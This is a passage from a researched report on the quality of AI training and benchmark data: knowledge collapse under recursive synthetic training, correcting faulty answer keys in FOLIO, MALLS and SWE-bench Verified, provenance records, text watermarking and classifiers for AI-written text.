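Confidence here is the probability the model assigns to its own answer. The researchers also measured word variety, perplexity, how often the model favoured one option, and a classifier's rating of how garbled the text was. They had an LLM judge, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rate the answers.

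### Results by synthetic share and prompt format

With 25% synthetic text, knowledge collapse began only in later generations. With 50% it began around the middle of the run. With 100% it began early, and the model soon stopped following instructions altogether. One history question, on why the Spanish came to the Americas, illustrates the pattern:

| Generation | 25% synthetic | 50% synthetic | 100% synthetic |
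|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Correct (0.999) | Correct (0.999) | Wrong (0.907) |
| 4 | Correct (0.945) | Wrong (0.928) | Unrelated text (0.078) |
| 6 | Wrong (0.936) | Wrong (0.979) | Unrelated text (0.013) |
| 10 | Wrong (0.982) | Wrong (0.927) | Gibberish (0.002) |

The numbers in brackets are the model's confidence. The correct answer was "Expanding territories under Spanish control", and the wrong one was always "Escaping oppression at home".

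The wording of the prompt also mattered. On US history with 50% synthetic text, Keisha and colleagues compared three formats:

| Format | Average accuracy | Generation of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers without letters | 72% | 8 |
| Lettered options | 58% | 7 |
| Lettered options after three solved examples | 41% | 6 |

If the same model fails a question in one format but answers it correctly in another, it has not lost the fact, so part of the decline is a failure to handle the prompt. The paper's averages also conflict with its significance test, whose figures imply a gap between formats only about a quarter as large as the averages show.

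### Why the middle stage is dangerous

Suppose a benchmark builder has a model write the answers to 1,000 questions and discards any that are badly formed or have a confidence below 0.9. If the model no longer follows instructions, the filter rejects nearly everything and the builder notices. But a model in the middle stage, with 60% accuracy, still writes well-formed, confident answers, so all 1,000 pass and the answer key contains 400 errors.

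A stricter confidence threshold might not filter out wrong answers. In the run with 25% synthetic text, the model assigned higher confidence to its wrong answer at generation 10 (0.982) than to its correct one at generation 4 (0.945). The ERI benchmark's clean-up program would also let through a false answer in the right form.

Some automatic measures even failed to detect gibberish. In the run with 100% synthetic text, the model's perplexity on its own output stayed stable from generation 5 to 10, while its perplexity on real text rose sharply. A program that estimates whether an answer agrees with the correct one gave higher scores late in the run, apparently because long stretches of gibberish shared words with the correct answers. Only comparison with facts from outside the loop reliably exposes the problem.

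### Subject-matched training text

Keisha and colleagues then tried to slow the loss by running the loop on WikiText passages about world religions. Accuracy on the world religions questions fell by 0.00054 per generation, about 15 times more slowly than the 0.00837 with general text. Over 15 generations, that is a loss of less than one question in 100, compared with about 13 in 100 with general text.

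The loss was clearly slower with subject-matched text in this run, but how many times slower is very uncertain. The significance test used 32 data points, which is consistent with one run of 16 generations for each kind of text. The scatter in those points implies a standard error of about 0.001 for each rate of loss, twice the smaller rate. The loss could have been only three times slower with subject-matched text, or that text could have prevented it entirely.

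The choice of passages may also have helped directly with the test. Keisha and colleagues selected them partly for their similarity to the MMLU questions, so some may contain the answers. For example, one question asks for another name for mudras in Buddhist art, and a passage explaining that they are hand gestures would reinforce that fact. The researchers acknowledge that the benefit did not carry over to other subjects.

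### Weaknesses in the evidence

The results are better evidence that format survives than that good prose does, although the main claim is that facts fail while fluency survives. The test questions hardly measure fluency, because a model that copies one of four listed answers will produce a well-formed phrase whether or not it can still write. When the models wrote freely, the classifier's ratings worsened at every synthetic share. By generation 8, the model trained only on synthetic text was repeating "neighboring kingdoms of the neighboring kingdoms".

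Not all the questions test remembered facts. The one about the Spanish comes with a passage about Hernán Cortés, so a model could get it wrong by misreading the passage.

The experiment also has no control in which the model trains for just as many generations on real text alone. That control matters because fine-tuning on new facts can itself make a model less accurate on facts it already knew, as Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) show in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not. As it learned the new facts, its accuracy on other facts it had known fell by about 15 percentage points from a peak of 93%. When they trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. The pattern was the same in models of up to 8 billion parameters.

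The main cause was interference between similar names. After learning that an invented city called "Bergadena" is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning even a million new facts about random codes instead of names caused almost no loss. So made-up names in synthetic text could displace real facts, but so could genuine Wikipedia articles about people and places that a small model had never learned. Keisha and colleagues' results cannot distinguish between these two causes.

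The write-up also contains mistakes. The main text and one appendix define α as the synthetic share of the training data, while another appendix defines it as the real share. The main text is almost certainly right, because the run at α = 1 ended in gibberish, which training on Wikipedia alone is unlikely to cause. The paper gives the judge's scale as both 1 to 3 and 1 to 5. Generation 0 is the unmodified model in every run, yet in the history example it answers correctly in two columns and wrongly in the third.

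The experiment supports testing factual accuracy separately from fluency, but it used one small model and 100 questions per subject, so it does not establish that larger models go through the same three stages.

### Does the pattern appear elsewhere?

The closest support comes from Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering*. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 to answer medical questions from a supplied text. In the recursive runs, each model after the first trained on its predecessor's answers. In the control runs, every model trained on the same 5,000 human-written answers. The table shows the change over three further generations, averaged over two runs:

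| Measure | 0.5B, recursive | 0.5B, control | 3B, recursive | 3B, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the diseases named in the reference answer (0 to 1) | −0.10 | −0.01 | −0.13 | +0.01 |
| Share of named diseases and chemicals found in the supplied text | −0.16 | +0.05 | −0.24 | +0.09 |
| Answer length in words | +6 | +4 | +18 | −5 |

The control makes it much more likely that the synthetic answers caused the decline, and the larger model did worse. But an answer can mention a disease that is missing from the reference or the supplied text without necessarily being wrong, and longer answers have more room for such additions. Repetition did not increase, but the researchers had blocked the models from repeating any three-token sequence, so this is weak evidence of good prose.

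Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, used an even closer control, trained on the same amount of fresh real text in each generation. After five generations on synthetic text, perplexity was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia-160M and 1.46 times for the larger Gemma-2-2B. Further training on real text changed perplexity much less. They did not test facts, so their result confirms the general damage but does not show the order in which abilities fail.

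In two other experiments, the order was nearly reversed. *ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) retrained Llama 3.2 1B over six stages, adding new Wikipedia text each time and having the model rewrite everything from earlier stages. The test of facts checked whether the model gave a true continuation of a passage a higher probability than a false one. Under ordinary training, the model's score on a grammar test fell from 75.1% to 63.3%, while its score on facts rose from 64.0% to 69.2%.

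The rise probably reflects the new articles, which the model had not read at the first stage. Accuracy on facts from the first batch of text, which the model rewrote at every stage, fell below 75% between the first and second rewriting. An overall score can therefore rise while the model loses older facts.

In *No Model Required*, Mitchell (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model in these recursive experiments, on its own documents for six generations. The text became highly repetitive, and a judge rated its coherence at only 2.2 out of 5. Yet the model's MMLU accuracy was still about 67.6%, with no significant decline, which shows that fluency does not always outlast facts. Each generation trained on only 40 documents and adjusted a small set of added parameters, which may have left most stored facts untouched.

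The claim has nevertheless spread. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) write in *SynthSentry* that "surface fluency is the last thing to go", but their small fine-tuning test found no loss of accuracy from synthetic text. The test used text from a single generation, so it does not rule out a loss over several generations.

Synthetic text can also teach facts well when it stays close to a source. In a test on 500 Wikipedia subjects, the 600-million-parameter SYNTH model in *It's All Training* outscored a model six times its size. Sources supported 41.7% of its claims, with unverifiable claims counted against it. The test favors a model whose training text came from Wikipedia, but it shows that machine-written text doesn't inherently harm factual accuracy.

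### Which facts go first

Rare words tend to disappear first from a loop, and Le (2026) found the same for rare facts in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*. Le invented 2,000 people, assigned each to one of 50 cities, and trained OPT-125m on sentences about where they live. The 200 best-known people appeared hundreds of times in each training set, the next 800 a few times, and the last 1,000 about once. Over ten generations, accuracy barely declined for the best-known people, but the model lost many facts about the others.

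Le describes the share of facts that a model knows, *q*, with the formula

*q*(next generation) = φ + (1 − φ) · σ · (1 − *u*) · *q*

Here φ is the chance that fresh human text supplies a fact, σ is the chance that copying preserves it, and *u* is the chance that it changes in the real world. If *u* = 0 and σ = 0.5, the share of facts known levels off at 95% when φ = 0.9, but at 33% when φ = 0.2. A benchmark of well-known facts could therefore miss most of the damage.

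The outcome also depends on where each generation starts. These results are for training sets with 30% fresh text, plus a comparison series with no synthetic text:

| Training | Correct when facts never change | Correct when 40% change each generation | Outdated answers when 40% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart from the original OPT-125m | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Continue from the previous generation | 65% | 28% | 21% |
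| Fresh text only | 55% | 53% | At most 3% |

A model whose training continues from its predecessor retains more information, including more that is no longer true. An outdated answer looks just like a correct one, and a reviewer who checks it against an old source would accept it.

Selecting the most plausible text makes the loss of rare material worse. When Le kept only the half of the output that OPT-125m rated most likely, the training data retained 5% of their original rare words after ten generations, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half. Le measured words, not facts, but filtering for smooth, predictable text could remove rare facts in the same way.

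### False statements that training rewards

A model can also learn its own false statements within a single training run. In reinforcement learning, it writes several answers to each question, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Developers often reward only the final answer, so training also reinforces all the reasoning that came before it. If a model reasons that Mount Everest is in Arizona, corrects itself, and then correctly names Everest as the highest mountain, the reward also reinforces the sentence about Arizona.

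Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested six open models with up to 30 billion parameters. They collected false statements from reasoning that had led to correct answers, turned each into a multiple-choice question, and checked how often the model chose the false statement before and after it was rewarded. The rate rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 for false statements about questions outside the training set, so general changes during training are an unlikely explanation.

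The models retained statements they had retracted almost as strongly as those they had not. They also became less likely to abstain on questions about the rewarded falsehoods. The labels for false statements and the other answer options came from GPT-4.1-mini, so some labels may be wrong. Choosing a false option in a test is also easier than stating it unprompted, though the probability of generating the rewarded statements also rose. Between 25% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false statement, so even a small effect on each could add up.

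## Revising an answer key with models and human reviewers

After an audit finds suspicious labels, someone has to decide which to change. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba et al., 2026) corrected parts of two benchmarks that test whether a model can translate English into formal logic. People wrote FOLIO, while GPT-4 wrote MALLS, though its makers said that people had checked the 1,000 items in its test set. In both, about 42% of the answers in the key were wrong.

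### Two logic benchmarks

First-order logic expresses a sentence as a formula that a program can reason with. One MALLS sentence reads "A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities." With ∧ for "and" and → for "if … then", the key gives

Vacation(*x*) ∧ Relaxing(*x*) → BeautifulScenery(*x*) ∧ EnjoyableActivities(*x*)

This has the condition backwards. It means that every relaxing vacation includes both things, so a model that translates the sentence correctly is marked wrong.

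Two reviewers trained in logic each checked half of the items and then cross-checked the other half. They marked a sentence as ambiguous if more than one formula was defensible. For example, "either monkeys or birds" may or may not allow an animal that is both.

| | FOLIO | MALLS |
|---|---|---|
| Items checked | 275 | 100 |
| Wrong formulas | 117 (42.5%) | 42 (42%) |
| – with invalid syntax | 29 | 3 |
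| – valid, but with the wrong meaning | 88 | 39 |
| Ambiguous sentences | 49 (17.8%) | 51 (51%) |

By this count, the human-written benchmark was no more accurate than the machine-written one. But 73 of the FOLIO items are stories of about six sentences each, and one bad sentence makes the whole story wrong. If each wrong story had only one bad sentence, about 18% of FOLIO's sentences would be wrong. That is a minimum, and the story Brunello and colleagues print as an example needed corrections in at least three sentences. If all 73 stories were that bad, the share would be about 41%, almost the same as in MALLS.

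FOLIO also has simpler labels for whether a conclusion follows from its story. Only 17 of these 202 labels (8.4%) needed correcting, perhaps because people can judge this without writing any logic.

The corrections raised the scores of all three models tested:

| Model | FOLIO, original → corrected | MALLS, original → corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9% → 74.2% | 66.0% → 86.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.5% → 58.5% | 52.1% → 68.0% |
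| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4% → 61.5% | 49.0% → 68.0% |

Gemma led on FOLIO before and after the revision, but correcting the wrong keys increased its lead over the second-best model from 2.5 to 12.7 points.

Part of the rise may be due to clearer questions rather than the better answer key. Each question comes with a list of the symbols that the model may use, and Brunello and colleagues corrected those lists too, for example by changing "Studen" to "Student".

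Gemma also gained points from wrong keys. Only 58 of the 100 original MALLS formulas were right, but Gemma matched 66, so it must have reproduced at least eight wrong ones. It may have made the same mistakes as GPT-4, or the symbols taken from a wrong formula may have led it to the same error.

### Sending reviewers to the likely errors

MALLS has about 28,000 items, too many for two experts to check. Brunello and colleagues therefore tested a way to decide what people should check first:

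1. A model receives the sentence, the permitted symbols and the formula in the key.
2. It answers "yes" if the formula is right, "no" if it is wrong, or "?" if it is unsure or the sentence is ambiguous.
3. Unless it answers "yes", it also writes a replacement, which goes into the dataset.
4. People check unreadable replies first, then the items marked "?", then "no", and finally "yes".

The table shows how much of each dataset a reviewer would have to check before 90% of its formulas were right, with Gemma as the model:

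| Method | FOLIO | MALLS |
|---|---|---|
| Original key, checked in random order | 76% | 76% |
| New formulas by Gemma, checked in random order | 61% | 29% |
| Gemma's verdicts and replacements, checked in the order above | 20% | 5% |

These savings come partly from the order in which items are checked and partly from replacements that nobody has checked. In the best MALLS run, one review was enough to reach 90%, so Gemma's replacements alone had raised the share of correct formulas from 58% to about 89%.

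These figures come from a simulated reviewer that never makes a mistake. The two real reviewers initially disagreed about whether the key was right for 9.1% of FOLIO items and 7% of MALLS items. The amount the reviewer has to check also depends on the model. With GPT-4o-mini, it was about 46% of FOLIO even with the most effective prompt.

The models were better at finding errors than at fixing them. Gemma marked only about 3% of FOLIO's correct formulas as wrong. But across three models and three datasets, the proposed formula was right in an average of 51% of the cases the model marked "no" and 28% of those it marked "?".

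Gemma marked about half of the items "yes", and over 97% of those were right. The remaining "yes" items are errors that the model missed, as the item response audit also did, and reviewers would reach them last. Checking a small random sample of the "yes" items would give an estimate of how many there are.

### When automatic corrections make a key worse

Suppose a model rechecks a benchmark and its answer replaces the key wherever the two differ. Let *e* be the share of keys that are wrong, *r* the share of wrong keys that the model corrects, and *f* the share of right keys that it overwrites with a wrong answer. The new share of wrong keys is

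*e*′ = *e*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

In a set of 1,000 items with *e* = 5%, *r* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.05, the model corrects 30 of the 50 wrong keys but makes about 48 of the 950 right ones wrong, so the error rate rises to 6.75%. If further rounds have the same *r* and *f*, the error rate settles at *f*/(*r* + *f*), or about 7.7%, where corrections and new mistakes balance.

Now suppose human reviewers check each change, approve all the real corrections and stop nine in ten of the bad ones. This reduces *f* to 0.005:

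| Round | Wrong keys without review | Wrong keys with review |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 6.75% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Long run | 7.7% | 0.8% |

Agreement between the model and the key rises with or without human review, so it can't be used to tell whether the key has improved. If the model's answers differ from the original key only on the 78 or so items it would change, they match about 92% of that key. After the first round without review, they match all of the revised key, although it is now worse. With review, they match only about 96%, because the reviewers have rejected most of the model's mistakes.

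Each later round is assumed to use a new model that makes its own independent mistakes. The same model would have little left to change after the first round, and models that share mistakes would leave the same wrong keys in place.

Automatic correction is worthwhile only if a key's error rate is above the balance point. With these values of *r* and *f*, that point is 7.7%, and overwriting a key with a lower error rate makes it worse. One round would take a key like the one in the MALLS sample from 42% wrong to about 20%. A perfect key can only get worse, and when Brunello and colleagues tested this on 213 logic exercises with verified answers, the models' replacements lowered accuracy by up to 5%.

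### Using the model's confidence

An earlier experiment with yes-or-no labels shows both outcomes. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) took 160 items from each of four datasets that record whether one text is factually consistent with another. They averaged the answers of GPT-4, PaLM 2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B over four prompts. Two experts then judged every item where the models disagreed with the original label.

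Changing a wrong yes-or-no label always makes it right, and changing a right one makes it wrong. The last column of this table is therefore the disputed share minus the share of original errors:

| Dataset | Disputed labels | Wrong originally | Wrong if every disputed label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 22.5% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 13.2% |
| VitaminC (fact-checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 9.4% |
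| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 16.3% |

Accepting all the models' answers would have made three of the four datasets worse. The experts did not recheck labels that the models accepted, so the figures in both error columns could be too low.

Overall, the models were right in about 46% of the disputes, so changing every disputed yes-or-no label would add more errors than it removed. The models were right in over two-thirds of the disputes where their average confidence was above 95%. Changing only those labels is therefore reasonable for training data, and Nahum and colleagues found that it improved the models they trained by up to 4%. For test sets, they recommend sending disputed items to experts, since almost a third of even the most confident changes could be wrong.

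The corrected labels also changed the ranking of nine models. GPT-4 rose from third to first, while DeBERTa-v3, a much smaller model trained on similar data with the original labels, fell from second to eighth. GPT-4 had an advantage because it was in the group of models used to choose which labels the experts reviewed, and every label that changed moved towards that group's answer. This probably does not explain most of its rise, since GPT-4o was not in the group and improved almost as much. However, GPT-4o is closely related to GPT-4.

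Maintainers can also delete a doubtful item instead of changing it. Namjoo and colleagues did this with TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions in which the wording often reveals the true answer. They cut it from 790 questions to 476, partly because someone would have had to verify any rewritten answers. Deletion cannot introduce a wrong key, but here it removed 40% of the questions. If maintainers delete every item on which a model's answer differs from the key, they may also lose the hardest questions.

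### What human reviewers miss

A second reader is useful even when the first is an expert, because experts make mistakes too. The two experts in the 2024 experiment agreed on 75.7% of the disputed items at first and on 93.2% after discussion. Of the labels they changed, 69.3% went from "consistent" to "inconsistent", usually because one of them had noticed an error that the other had missed.

Nahum and colleagues hid both the original label and the models' answer from their experts. A reviewer who checks a model's suggested correction sees the model's answer and may accept it because it looks plausible. In the example above, reviewers who rejected only half of the bad changes would leave 4% of the keys wrong in the long run, instead of 0.8%. Reviewers who approved everything would leave 7.7% wrong, the same as no review. A maintainer could measure how often reviewers accept bad changes by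 planting suggestions known to be wrong.

People also miss errors they are not specifically looking for. For example, peer review left most of the suspect references in biology preprints unchanged.

Crowd workers are cheaper than experts, but their labels can be very unreliable. For the same 2024 experiment, three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled each of 400 items. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.07. Of the texts that all three called consistent, 37.9% were inconsistent. Nahum and colleagues deliberately recruited workers without special training, so these figures do not apply to carefully selected and trained ones.

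Veselovsky and colleagues reported in 2023 that some crowd workers also use language models to do their work. A maintainer who hires people to check a model's labels may therefore get another model's answers. Asking several people is the usual safeguard, but it is less effective when they consult the same chatbot, because their answers are not independent.

The 1,200 crowd labels cost $572, or about 48 cents each, including two small pilot studies. Nahum and colleagues estimate that labels from language models are 100 to 1,000 times cheaper than human ones. Because of this gap, maintainers will rarely have people check every item, so the choice of which items to check matters a great deal.

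### Judging research proposals

Models are much less useful as reviewers when there is no clear right answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four reading each proposal. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

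The researchers often disagreed. Before discussion, a preference taken from one researcher's scores matched those of researchers in the other pair 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, the figure was 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence, but only 49% for all preferences. Discussion helped to identify a small group of preferences that others were more likely to share, but it did not increase agreement overall.

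The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals that one confident researcher scored at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores agree with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most others were close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

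Some of the models' errors had little to do with research judgement. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

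A model that disagrees with this key may be right, because each label is one researcher's opinion and other researchers would reject about a quarter of them. The results still give maintainers a reason not to let models decide such labels alone, because a model that is right little more than half the time would overwrite many good labels, and nobody could look up the correct answer afterwards.

### Proof checkers

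Some answers can be checked without relying on a model's or a person's opinion. For example, a proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and results already proved. The result does not depend on who wrote the proof or how often the author made mistakes along the way.

Developers can safely use a theorem as ground truth for training and scoring once a program has checked its proof, even if a model wrote the proof. The program can also check proofs that are too long for any group of reviewers to read.

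A proof checker does not establish that a formal statement means what people think it means. Most of the wrong formulas in FOLIO and MALLS were valid logic that expressed the wrong thing, so a checker would not have rejected them. Brunello and colleagues also ran FOLIO's original formulas through Z3, a program that works out what follows from a set of formulas. Its conclusions differed from the published labels 18% of the time, mostly because the formulas were wrong. People therefore still have to read the formal statement, even when a program has checked everything that follows from it. If a model translates thousands of ordinary sentences into logic and then proves things about them, the translations need as much checking as any other answer key.

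In Wu and colleagues' networks, models need a link to reliable data to avoid collapse. A proof checker can provide that link, but only for mathematics and other subjects that can be stated formally.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Software tests work similarly. SWE-bench gives a model real problems to fix from 12 open-source Python projects. It provides the problem description and the code, but not the tests. A fix counts as correct if it passes both the tests that came with the original human fix and older tests that check that nothing else has broken.

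Some of these tests rejected good solutions, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems. Three engineers examined each problem independently, and the 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified, now a standard measure of coding ability.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that many faults had survived that review. The company had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and a further team rechecked the faults they found:

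| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests require a particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% |
| Tests require something that the description omits | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |
| Total | 59.4% |

In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description doesn't include that name, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another, the original programmer fixed three bugs at once. The description covers only one, but the tests check all three.

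The 59.4% applies only to the problems that o3 found difficult, and amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could solve those without inside knowledge, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%. The research group Epoch AI had earlier judged the benchmark's error rate "relatively low", which may have been reasonable when models still failed many of the sound problems. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

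Some models had seen information about the problems before being tested. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly request, and GPT-5.2's reasoning included details of it from the software's release notes. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of some problems or their original fixes from memory. A faulty test therefore works much like a wrong answer key, because it favours a model that has seen the expected answer over one that solves the problem in its own way.

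OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer one on which it found less evidence of memorisation. It also proposed keeping new tasks private and having trained people grade the solutions, although human grading costs much more than running tests.

Tests can also accept bad work. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the AI evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review fixes that had passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of them. Passing shows only that a fix does what the tests check, and maintainers also have to consider whether they want the code in their project.

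## Recording and detecting where data came from

A maintainer who corrects a wrong answer key also has to find its copies. For example, MMLU-Pro introduced an error into the hawk problem's key when it copied the problem from SciBench, and JudgeBench then used the wrong key. A provenance record states where a piece of data came from and what people or programs have done to it since. Without one, developers have to infer the origin from marks in the data or from the text itself.

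### What a record holds

Zhang and colleagues list provenance among the qualities that make synthetic data trustworthy, but in their overview of six kinds of data, only images and video have a measure for it. A text benchmark can start with a few fields per item. A record for MMLU-Pro's copy of the hawk problem might look like this (the number, dates, reviewer and hash are invented):

| Field | Entry |
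|---|---|
| Item and version | 0417, version 1 |
| Original source | Calculus textbook |
| Copied from | SciBench, hawk problem, version 1 |
| Date | 12 April 2024 |
| Model and version | GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) wrote the incorrect options |
| Edits | Added options; key changed from 209.1 to 198.7 |
| Checked by | Reviewer 3, for wording only |
| Hash | 9f2c71 |

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from the exact text. Changing even a comma gives a different code, so users can check that they have the version the record describes. The "Edits" field might have prevented this error, because a program can halt any conversion that changes a key until a person explains the change.

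A training document needs the same fields, plus its web address, the date a crawler captured it, and any sign of AI authorship, such as a detector's score. The record should also include the detector's version, since a newer version may score the same text differently. The screening tool SynthSentry, by Myakala and colleagues, also records the threshold, the reference text, and the role of the person who approved the decision.

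### An update, an error report and a recall

With such records, the item's later history could go like this:

1. **Update.** The maintainers reword a clumsy option and publish version 2. They keep version 1 available because published scores refer to it.
2. **Error report.** A reader recalculates the distance and gets 209.1. The maintainers follow the "Copied from" field to SciBench, find 209.1 there, and conclude that the error arose in their own conversion.
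3. **Correction.** Version 3 has the right key, and its record says who recalculated it and how.
4. **Recall.** The maintainers look for every item copied from version 1 or 2, then for every item copied from those. This leads to JudgeBench. Reversing its label would not help, because both of the chatbot answers it compares are wrong, so its maintainers withdraw the pair.
5. **Rescoring.** Anyone who stored the models' answers recalculates the affected scores.

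SciBench needs no correction here. The error in the 150-apples problem was in the source, GSM8K, so the recall would start there and extend to GSM-MC.

Recalling a faulty item is the difficult step, because a dataset's records list its sources but not the datasets that later copied from it. JudgeBench copied from MMLU-Pro, but MMLU-Pro's maintainers may never have heard of JudgeBench. To find copies, they need a shared register or a search for similar text, since matching hashes finds only exact copies. A faulty item also can't be recalled from a model that has already learned it. The model's developer can only look up which training runs used the item and decide whether to retrain.

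### Watermarks in generated text

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, the watermarking method Google uses in Gemini. Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026).

A language model normally picks each token at random, according to its probabilities. SynthID-Text replaces this with a knockout tournament:

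1. A program combines the last four tokens with a secret key to produce a number, the seed. Anyone with the key can reproduce it.
2. The seed determines *m* scores for every token, one per round. Each score is 0 or 1, as if from a coin flip.
3. The model draws 2^*m* candidates according to its usual probabilities, so the same token can appear several times.
4. The candidates meet in pairs. In the first round, the token with the higher first score wins, and ties are random. The second round uses the second scores, and so on until one token remains.

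Suppose the model gives "grey" and "overcast" the same probability after "The weather today was cold and". The scores then influence which one it writes. The scores change with the preceding words, so they do not favour either word overall.

To test a text of *T* tokens, a program with the key recalculates the scores and averages them:

score = (1/(*mT*)) · Σ *g*

where *g* stands for each token's score in each round. Text written without the key should average about 0.5. Watermarked text should average more, because tokens with a score of 1 tended to win.

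Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, so a text of 200 tokens has 6,000 scores. The average of 6,000 coin flips stays below 0.515 about 99% of the time, so a detector with that threshold gives 1% false alarms. If watermarked text averages 0.53, the detection rate depends on length as follows:

| Tokens | Threshold for 1% false alarms | Watermarked texts detected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.547 | 20% |
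| 50 | 0.530 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.521 | 83% |
| 200 | 0.515 | 99% |

The 0.53 is only an example, since the real average depends on how much the next word could vary. If a sentence about Newton has reached "Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica", so all the candidates are the same token and the tournament changes nothing. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models tend to concentrate probability on fewer next words, which also weakens the watermark.

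Answer keys are the worst case for watermark detection. A watermark can't show whether a model supplied answers such as "2001" or "209.1 metres", because each is only a few tokens long and has one correct value. A watermark would be easier to detect in the long explanations in ERI's reference answers.

In tests with false alarms fixed at 1%, SynthID-Text detected more watermarked texts than Gumbel sampling, an earlier watermark that also preserves quality. The detector can also leave uncertain texts unclassified, and it can then detect 95% of the remaining watermarked texts with 1% false alarms. Across about 20 million Gemini responses, the rates of positive and negative user ratings with and without the watermark differed by no more than 0.02%.

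*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* lists filtering by watermark among the proposed remedies for collapse. Such a filter would miss a great deal of AI text on today's web, because paraphrasing weakens the watermark and people who run open models can leave it out. Each company also has its own key, so a developer cleaning a web crawl would need detector access from every major provider. According to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic's text detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and for some businesses that need to check their own output.

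A watermark also doesn't show who had the ideas. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to tidy or translate their own drafts could mark them as AI output. Light proofreading carries little risk because nearly all the words are still the writer's. But Claude chooses every word of a translation, so a strict filter would delete a human essay that Claude had translated.

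### Signed metadata

Files can also carry a signed note about their origin. The common standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and camera makers and photo-editing software use it. When Claude creates a PNG or JPEG image, Anthropic adds such a note to the file's metadata and signs it with a secret key. Other software can then verify who signed the note and whether anyone has changed it.

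Checking a signature doesn't involve the statistical uncertainty of detecting a watermark. A signature is practically impossible to forge without the secret key, but it can be removed by taking a screenshot, re-saving the file or converting it to another format, and it is lost when text is copied out of a document. A missing signature is therefore weak evidence of a file's origin. A valid signature shows that Claude processed the file, though the data in it may have come from a person.

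Digital signatures would suit benchmarks because a dataset usually stays in one file. If maintainers signed each release together with its records, users could tell the official version from an altered copy.

### Classifiers for AI-written text

A classifier learns to recognise AI text from examples, so it needs no cooperation from the company whose model wrote the text. Drayson and colleagues trained three classifiers on human writing from ten domains and the output of 27 language models. They then tested them on similar text, and on text from four new domains and a model that was not in the training data, GPT-4:

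| Classifier | Accuracy on similar text | Accuracy on new domains and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 94.0% | 80.6% |
| DeBERTaV3 | 95.4% | 81.2% |
| ModernBERT | 94.8% | 86.1% |

The drop matters because a web crawl always contains text on unfamiliar subjects and from newer models. Dathathri and colleagues point out that classifiers may also give more false alarms on text by non-native speakers. Classifiers need retraining as AI writing becomes more like human writing.

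Even a good classifier leaves some synthetic text behind. Suppose 30% of 1,000 documents are synthetic, and a classifier catches 90% of these with 5% false alarms:

| | Total | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 300 | 270 | 30 |
| Human | 700 | 35 | 665 |

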